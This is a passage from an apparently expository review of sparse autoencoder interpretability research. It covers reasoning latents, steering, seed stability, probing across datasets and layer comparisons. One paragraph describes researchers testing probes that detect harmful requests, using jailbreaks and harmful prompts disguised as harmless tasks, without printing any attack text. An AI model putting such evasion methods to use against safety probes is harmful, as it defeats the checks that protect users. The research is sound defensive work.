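They set three conditions for a "genuine reasoning feature". The latent must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also keep firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but preserves the logic.

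Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the tokens and reasoning texts that most strongly activated a latent, and asked it to propose a pattern that the latent might detect. Gemini then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the latent's top reasoning texts. The researchers ran all ten texts through the studied model. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent's value exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the value stayed below 5% of that maximum.

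This continued until there were three false positives and three false negatives, up to a maximum of ten rounds. Gemini then reviewed the evidence and classified the latent. None of the 248 latents met the conditions, nor did any of the 126 examined in the other eight configurations.

Latent 4010, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, is an example. One of the reasoning texts that activated it most strongly is a calculation of how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more. The latent fired about as strongly on a false positive that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and then describes crumbs from dinner. It barely fired on a false negative that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and then adds the 2 others to reach 9. Gemini's interpretation was that the latent detects the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to".

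Token injection had missed this latent, probably because it used sequences of at most three tokens and the phrase is longer. The injection test can therefore understate the role of cues as well as overstate it.

### How much the counterexamples prove

The conditions are strict, so a latent could fail even if it responded correctly to most texts. Suppose a reasoning latent responded wrongly to one in ten of Gemini's texts. Ten rounds would produce 50 texts of each kind, and the chance of finding at least three false positives and three false negatives among them would be about 79%.

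The real latents failed much faster than this. Ma and colleagues report the length of the search for 153 latents, and 75% of the searches ended within two rounds. Each latent in that 75% therefore gave at least three wrong responses to ten or fewer texts of each kind. If a latent erred independently on one text in ten, this would happen less than 1% of the time. So if the counterexamples were valid, most of the latents did not fail narrowly.

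Some of the counterexamples are questionable. One false positive describes a person working out whether a car's tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure and deciding which tyre looks low, which is simple practical reasoning. Another is a plan for answering a question about sourdough, starting with the biology of fermentation, and it reads much like the reasoning texts.

Some false negatives have the opposite problem, in that the paraphrase leaves out the concept. The top texts for latent 491 include a plan for answering a question about AI ethics by considering where problems might arise, starting with the training data. One supposed paraphrase states only that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. It contains no planning, so a latent that represented planning should not fire on it. Small changes to an input can also alter which latents fire even when the meaning stays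 the same, so a latent's failure to fire on a paraphrase does not always identify the cue it responds to.

Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the texts and made the final classification, so a mistaken idea of what counts as reasoning could affect all three steps. Only the activation values did not come from Gemini. The paper prints sample counterexamples for all 20 latents from one configuration, so readers can judge those. But it does not apply the procedure to latents for simpler concepts, such as chess or French text. If those latents also failed, a flaw in the test would be a more likely explanation than anything specific to reasoning.

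Another limitation is that the excerpts are only 64 tokens long, or a few sentences. Ma and colleagues write in their appendix that they truncated the texts, which would mostly leave the openings of the solutions, where a model restates the problem and announces a plan. This probably helps explain why so many latents detect phrases like "I need to". Backtracking or checking an answer often happens much later and depends on what came before, so the selection step could easily miss a latent for either.

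Finally, all the tests concern single latents, but a network might represent reasoning through a combination of many latents, none of which tracks it alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out this possibility, or the existence of latents that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning. The Gemma SAEs also had only 16,384 latents each, and larger dictionaries might contain more specific latents.

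Despite these limits, the main criticism of contrastive selection still holds. A latent that is more active on reasoning text may be responding only to a stock phrase, and the comparison used to select it cannot detect this. Ma and colleagues suggest the same caution for other behaviours, such as refusing a request, where latents can correlate with particular phrases.

### Comparing good and bad reasoning

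Solutions differ from web text in style, subject and format as well as in reasoning, so comparing the two can confuse reasoning with these other differences. Comparing good reasoning with bad should avoid some of them. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using text that a language model produced during reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a problem earns a reward. They separated high-reward from low-reward attempts and trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for both groups.

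A small subset of latents separated good attempts from bad ones well, but most of the difference between the two groups came from whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the good attempts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The box, the length of the text and a finished reasoning section together distinguished good from bad attempts with an AUC of 0.70. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.75–0.83.

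Nagilla and colleagues still found two readable latents among those that separated the groups, one for symbolic mathematics and one for procedural and evaluative language. They present these as illustrations and do not claim to have isolated reasoning. They used a different contrast from Ma and colleagues but had the same difficulty, because complete solutions and good reasoning tend to occur together.

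### What steering shows

If a latent represents reasoning, strengthening it might change how well a model solves problems. Ma and colleagues tested this with the three top-ranked latents at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. While the model worked on problems, they added each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled to twice the latent's highest value on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on AIME (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

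| Latent | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes "minimal", and Ma and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for the ICML conference that changing such latents has little effect on benchmark performance. This fits latent 578 but not the other two. Changing latent 1053 reduced GPQA accuracy by almost two thirds, and changing latent 0 reduced the number of correct AIME answers from eight to three.

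These losses do not show that the latents represent reasoning either. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give about 25%. The steered model's accuracy of 13.6% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. A large enough push in almost any direction can damage a model's output, and the paper gives no results for a random direction of the same length. The experiment shows that strengthening these latents did not improve accuracy, but it cannot show what they represent.

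### The earlier case for reasoning latents

Earlier studies had drawn more positive conclusions. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that fired selectively on words associated with reasoning, according to Ma and colleagues. Several of the same researchers later worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Other groups selected latents using contrastive methods and found that strengthening them made models reason at greater length or with more confidence.

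The strongest evidence in favour is that interventions can change how a model reasons. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) extracted directions associated with behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, then tested them on 50 new reasoning tasks. Adding a direction to the residual stream made the associated behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. Most behaviours had clearly different directions.

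Ma and colleagues cite this study alongside work on SAE latents, but its steering vectors are not SAE latents. Its results are about the network itself, and they are relevant to the assumption behind Theorem 3.1 that reasoning has no stable direction apart from its cue.

Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for such steering results. Strengthening a latent for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model may then backtrack because it learned in training that backtracking usually follows that word. The intervention would then change the model's reasoning even though the latent represented only a word. Researchers could test this by preventing the steered model from writing the usual cue words and checking whether it still backtracked more often.

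The two sides have not tested the same latents. For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but selected candidates by Cohen's $d$ instead of the original word-based method. Up to 46% of these candidates responded strongly to injected tokens, and none of the 40 context-dependent latents examined met the conditions for a reasoning feature. This casts doubt on contrastive selection from that SAE but does not directly refute the original selection. However, a latent chosen for its response to reasoning words would be especially likely to respond to those words in ordinary text.

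### Sparse autoencoders for longer passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, accept much of the criticism but attribute the problem to encoding one token at a time. They point out that a person can describe backtracking without saying "wait", for example by proposing a different route after finding the first one blocked. They trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk design averages the activations in a chunk and reconstructs this average.

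Averaging reduces the influence of isolated words. In a chunk of 64 tokens, a component present at only one token shrinks to 1/64 of its size, while a component present at every token keeps its full size. An SAE trained on these averages is therefore more likely to learn a topic or activity that lasts for the whole chunk. Repeated words and formatting also remain after averaging, so the method does not remove all surface cues.

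Wang and colleagues removed the verbal cues for backtracking and tested whether the SAEs could still detect it. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of cases, while two token-level designs each detected less than 5%. The researchers also sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and checked whether the texts that activated each latent shared a concept that no simple surface rule could explain. This was true of 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of BatchTopK latents.

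The backtracking result suggests that the network's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the words that usually accompany it, and that token-level latents largely miss this information. This supports the findings of Ma and colleagues about ordinary SAEs but weakens any inference that the network itself represents only cues. However, the 66% figure is a recall rate, which does not count false alarms. Detecting backtracking in a passage also does not establish that the network uses the same information when it backtracks.

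*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) makes a similar case for treating each reasoning step as a unit. It reports that token-level latents predicted most properties of a step about as poorly as simple statistical guesses, even when another network combined the latents from all the step's tokens. Step-level latents did much better. However, the properties include the step's length and first token, so good predictions do not necessarily show that the latents capture the reasoning.

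### Whether single-token latents matter

The network may use what a latent represents even when the latent responds only to a word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with latents for individual tokens. These are easier to check than latents for reasoning, because the token shows whether the label is right.

They selected latents whose decoder directions closely matched the embedding of one token and no other. Wherever such a latent fired, they subtracted its contribution from the activation $a$:

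$$a' = a - f_i\,w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's value and $w_i$ its decoder direction. They then ran the rest of the network and measured the change in the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability for the next token. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

Cho and colleagues ran 208 such tests, each on one layer of a model with one set of SAEs. In 178 of them, removing single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents. The way the latents were selected could explain part of this difference, since a direction that resembles a token's embedding may also affect that token's logit directly. When they used comparison latents with similar alignment to the embeddings, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

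The average effect was often small. For nouns other than names, which made up about half of the latents, the token's logit dropped by an average of 0.063. If the other logits stay the same, this reduces the token's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41%. "Causally necessary" therefore means that removing these latents measurably affects one prediction, not that the model can't process the word without them.

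Removing a latent in an early layer disrupted the layers that followed, while removing one in a late layer mainly changed the output directly. A test that measures only the final output could therefore underestimate the role of early latents.

The results also varied between collections of SAEs. Removing a latent left the token's rank among the model's predictions roughly unchanged for 96–98% of latents in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, compared with 62–71% in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Other parts of the activation apparently compensated more often in the Llama models. But the language models differ as well as the SAEs, so the comparison does not show which of the two is responsible.

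Cho and colleagues removed this ambiguity by comparing BatchTopK and *Gemma Scope* SAEs on the same Gemma models. They matched 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens and found that removing the BatchTopK latents disrupted later layers more. *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU, but the activation function alone does not seem to explain the gap, because JumpReLU latents had the larger effect in a smaller test that varied only this function. They therefore recommend repeating the removal test whenever researchers switch to a different set of SAEs, even if both sets contain a latent for the same word.

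## Repeating the training and changing the data: which latents survive

The effect of removing a single-token latent depended on which collection of SAEs it came from, even for the same word and model. As a more basic check, researchers can retrain the SAE from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, and see whether the latent reappears, as it should if it reflects something in the network. They can also test the same latent on different text. If it tracks a concept, it should still respond to that concept in another language, format or subject.

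Neither test is conclusive. In most seed comparisons, every SAE is trained on the same text in the same order, so a latent that reflects a quirk of that text can reappear each time. A bias in the loss also recurs in every run. In the earlier example of two colours and two shapes, the L1 penalty favours latents for combinations such as "red square", so repeated runs could all produce the same wrong dictionary. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has no such bias, so one run might learn "red" and another "red square" from the same network. Failure on new text is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have picked the wrong latent when a better one was available.

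### Matching latents from two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Latents have no fixed order, so the first latent of one SAE may correspond to the 20,000th of another. They therefore paired the latents of different SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both runs.

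Chance matches in large dictionaries have cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below this threshold, but the decoder directions for related concepts can exceed it. In the colour-and-shape example, those for "red" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.71.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and the fitted curve levelled off above zero.

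Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. An accurate description therefore does not guarantee that a second training run would find the same latent.

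### Size, sparsity and design

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied these differences with many more seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95, using only decoder directions and the same threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared designs, all with 16,384 latents:

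| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Among these SAEs, the better the reconstruction, the lower the agreement.

Longer training helps up to a point. The unstable share of the TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

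Stability also depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in both of two other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at a time, compared with 56% when 128 were active and 3% when 256 were. With 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

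Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with dictionaries twice as large. In their ordinary SAEs, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7. A percentage for how much SAEs agree on a network therefore means little without the training details.

### What the unstable latents do

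Unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of stable and unstable latents, making the unstable samples four times as large to allow for their lower activity. Switching off the unstable latents still made much less difference to explained variance and to the model's predictions. Their descriptions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones.

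Latents may differ between seeds because many features lie in the same plane. An SAE can reconstruct activations in that plane from many different sets of directions, so runs with different seeds may learn different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

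In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also spanned similar subspaces, but these were far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the residual stream's. Two runs can share a subspace of that size and still have no latent directions in common. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

When the same comparison was run on a randomly initialised GPT-2, far fewer latents were stable than with the trained network, although descriptions of the random network's latents could still score well on detection. Repeating the training therefore revealed a difference between the two networks that automated interpretability scores do not always show.

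The result is a little surprising because a random network passes on one fixed vector per token, so latents for single tokens might be expected to recur. A likely reason is that these SAEs had far fewer latents than GPT-2 has tokens, so each run had to group tokens together. With random embeddings, no grouping is more natural than another. If the SAEs had at least as many latents as there are tokens, more latents might recur across runs, even on a random network.

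Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a latent's stability from a single run. A classifier using six simple statistics reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

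Matched latents mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not. So although a crowded latent might have more chances to match something nearby, most of the matches were probably not between merely related concepts.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary adds latents to those in a smaller one and also replaces some of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller one's error, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the two SAEs probably overlap, and the new latent should replace an old one.

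One study compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of them fired on "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary. Other latents in large dictionaries resembled several latents from a smaller one, as "red square" resembles both "red" and "square".

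Leask and colleagues studied such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

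Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The meta-SAE does not show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts, because it explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and is also an SAE, trained to produce sparse descriptions.

### The training text

Researchers have studied the effect of the training text less than the effect of the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which argues that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the studied model. *FaithfulSAE* reports that SAEs trained on the model's own output agree more across seeds.

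Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on conversations in which the model replied. The original *Gemma Scope* SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, but on no such conversations. The new training produced latents that were better at detecting harmful requests, so a dictionary may lack a concept simply because the concept was rare in its training text. Continuing to train the existing SAEs worked about as well as starting from scratch, which means a dictionary can adapt to new text with fairly little compute.

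### Two ways to increase agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did comparably well on *SAEBench*. The method requires several full training runs. Some latents also became less repeatable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

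Jedryszek and Crook changed only the loss, adding a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Among latents that remained in use, the share that passed a strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, most latents died in the process. With 40 active latents, the number still in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If the reported shares apply at this setting, the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they did not test this.

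The remaining latents in the penalised SAE were more effective for steering, with a success rate of 13.0%, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. This comparison covers only latents that received a valid description, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the penalised one.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Researchers have tested sparse probes on unfamiliar text to check whether latents match their labels, which seed tests do not measure. A probe can fail on this text because its latents stop responding to the concept, or because the training examples led to a poor choice of latents. The score does not show which happened.

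In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, directly on the model's activations.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes. This comparison measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

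Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, they often did worse than logistic regression.

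One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French. The latent itself failed here, and combining it differently with other latents could not have made it respond to French.

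The researchers also checked whether the choice of latents was at fault. A language model ranked eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and the researchers removed the least relevant first. On two of the three tasks tested, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from switching to unfamiliar text, so misleading latents were not the main problem.

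The results also depend on the strength of the baseline. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used the highest values across all tokens of a prompt. In a similar test by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of datasets when the baselines used only the last token, and on 8.7% when they could also learn which tokens to attend to.

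### Answerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that detect whether a question can be answered from the information given, a more abstract target than a narrow phrase such as "living room". They searched the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. Their baseline was a linear probe on the same model's residual stream.

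On new SQuAD questions, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probe about 0.9. Both methods gave uneven results on other datasets. At layer 31, some latents matched the linear probe on IDK, which resembles SQuAD, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, some latents did well while the linear probe did badly. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy over the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

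Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately and found one with over 80% accuracy each time. They conclude that good latents exist but the standard search misses them, which would be a failure of the probe.

But high accuracy on one dataset does not show that a latent represents answerability. A latent that activates on famous names would do well on the celebrity questions. In the equations dataset, the unanswerable examples contain an undefined variable, so a latent that activates on unfamiliar letters might do well there. The dictionary may contain a separate latent for each kind of question and none for answerability in general, in which case a better search would not find a general one.

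### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards, to some harmful prompts. They also wrapped some in harmless tasks, such as counting the words of a harmful sentence. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks from those in training.

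A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. No single latent from the original SAEs could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

To test whether the SAE was losing information, the team trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction rather than on selected latents. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. After the team trained the SAE on conversations, the gap on unfamiliar data was 0.039. So some of the failure came from the dictionary, not from the choice of latents.

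The rest is harder to explain. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, or that it may represent misleading cues as well as real ones. They also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar text. Still, these findings and other groups' negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

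### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tasks start with a concept and labelled examples of it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are the wrong test of what SAEs do best. People must name a concept before they can train a supervised probe for it, but an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a bias in a model's output.

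Smith and colleagues had one such success when they found that a latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among those that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and these corrections probably helped the linear probe too. They still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained failures in models.

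Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human- and AI-written text. A latent that mostly fired on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running their logistic regression classifier on millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. They think the remaining advantage of SAEs is partly convenience, since public tools already supply descriptions of latents. An SAE can also separate several cues that a single classifier would merge into one direction.

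Researchers can use unreliable latents for exploration as long as they check each candidate against the data. The main problem with seed dependence is then that they miss some candidates. In the Pythia experiment, about a third of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs, so a researcher who trains only one will miss some candidates that another run would have produced.

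## Comparing layers: what a dictionary for one layer cannot show

Retraining an SAE at the same layer shows whether a latent recurs there, but not which layers formed the feature or what later layers do with it. To find out, researchers have compared dictionaries from different layers, but copied latents, features that several layers build together, and effects that depend on later layers complicate the comparison.

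### Duplication, joint formation and function

Suppose layer 3 of a transformer writes a direction for "is written in French" into the residual stream, and no later layer cancels it. Separate SAEs at layers 4 to 10 can then each learn a latent for it, which gives seven latents for one feature. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) lists this redundancy among the drawbacks of training an SAE for every layer. One public set of *Gemma Scope* SAEs has 16,384 latents at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, or about 426,000 in total. If many of these are copies of latents at other layers, the SAEs have learned far fewer distinct features than that.

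A dictionary can also make a feature seem to originate in one layer when several layers built it. Suppose that layers 4 and 5 each add 0.5 along a direction, so the value along it is 0.5 after layer 4 and 1.0 after layer 5. A latent that fires only above 0.8 is inactive at layer 4 and active at layer 5, even though the two layers contributed equally. Removing either layer's contribution would lower the final value to 0.5 and stop the latent from firing.

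Finally, knowing where a latent fires does not reveal its function. Take a neuron in a later layer that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two latents. In a text where both are 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, and removing the first latent lowers this to 0. In a text where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the first latent. The first latent has the same value in both texts but affects the neuron in only one.

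### A single dictionary for all layers

Training one dictionary on activations from every layer avoids the copies. Yun, Chen and colleagues did this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) for a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used sparse coding, which finds the latent values for each activation by optimisation instead of with a trained encoder. They then averaged the 1,000 largest values of each dictionary direction at every layer. The averages changed smoothly from layer to layer, which the researchers took as a sign that features develop gradually and then fade.

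One direction came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the body". At layer 0, its average value was the same for the verb as for other uses, such as "left hand". At layer 2, its values were higher for the verb, and by layer 4 the values for the verb and other uses hardly overlapped. A classifier that used only this value at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 0.965, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech (0.963).

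Other patterns appeared later. For several directions, Yun and colleagues checked how many of the 200 words with the highest values fitted the direction's apparent pattern:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
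| Measurement converted in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

At layers 4 and 6, the direction for converted measurements responded to other text with parentheses and numbers, such as journal references. One direction can therefore respond to different things at different layers.

The smooth curves average over different words at each layer, so they do not show how a feature develops at a single token. To examine this more closely, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one TopK SAE on a model's residual stream, treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, as in the French example.

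For each token $t$ and latent $j$, they calculated how the latent's activity was distributed over the layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the latent's value at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is 0 if the latent is active at only one layer, and 4 if it is equally active at layers 4 to 10.

In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same latent tended to be active at different layers in different texts, but at only one or a few layers for any given token. When Lawson and colleagues combined 10 million tokens, a typical latent was active at many layers, and the variance of its active layer was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents. The variance at a single token was only about 1–10% of the latent's own variance across tokens. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over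 its layers, these percentages would give a single-token variance of roughly 1 or less, compared with 4 for a latent that stays active for seven layers.

This result suggests that seven simultaneous copies are an extreme case, but it does not show that the features themselves disappear so quickly. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, so a feature whose component stays the same length makes up a smaller share of each later activation, and its latent may no longer be among the 32 that the SAE keeps. The network might also represent a feature along a slightly different direction at each layer, and the SAE would then use different latents for it as depth increases.

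Lawson and colleagues partly tested the second possibility with the tuned lens, a set of learned transformations that convert each layer's activations into the format of the last layer. With the tuned lens, latents stayed active over somewhat more layers at a single token, but the overall pattern remained. Latents also spanned more layers in larger models, where activations in neighbouring layers are more alike.

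### Matching latents between layers

Most public SAEs cover one layer each, so to compare layers, researchers have to match the latents after training. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired latents from different layers of Gemma 2 one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between weights. Before matching, they scaled each decoder direction by the latent's firing threshold because activations grow with depth.

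GPT-4o mini then compared the written descriptions of matched latents. In the early layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The share rose after layer 10, and from there similarity declined gradually over about five layers. The early failures may come from differences in the SAEs' L0, which was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. Matching worked better between SAEs with more similar L0. One-to-one matching also gives every latent a partner, even if the other dictionary has no good match.

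Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matched latents by skipping a layer and using them to reconstruct its output from the activation before it. Beyond layer 10, this hardly increased the model's prediction loss. However, passing on the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier activation, without any matching, worked about as well. The test therefore shows that neighbouring activations are similar, but it gives little evidence about whether the latents are matched correctly.

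In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used the cosine similarity between decoder directions to trace where a latent came from. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found the closest latent in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and the output of its MLP (which processes each token separately). A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on, while one only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP created it.

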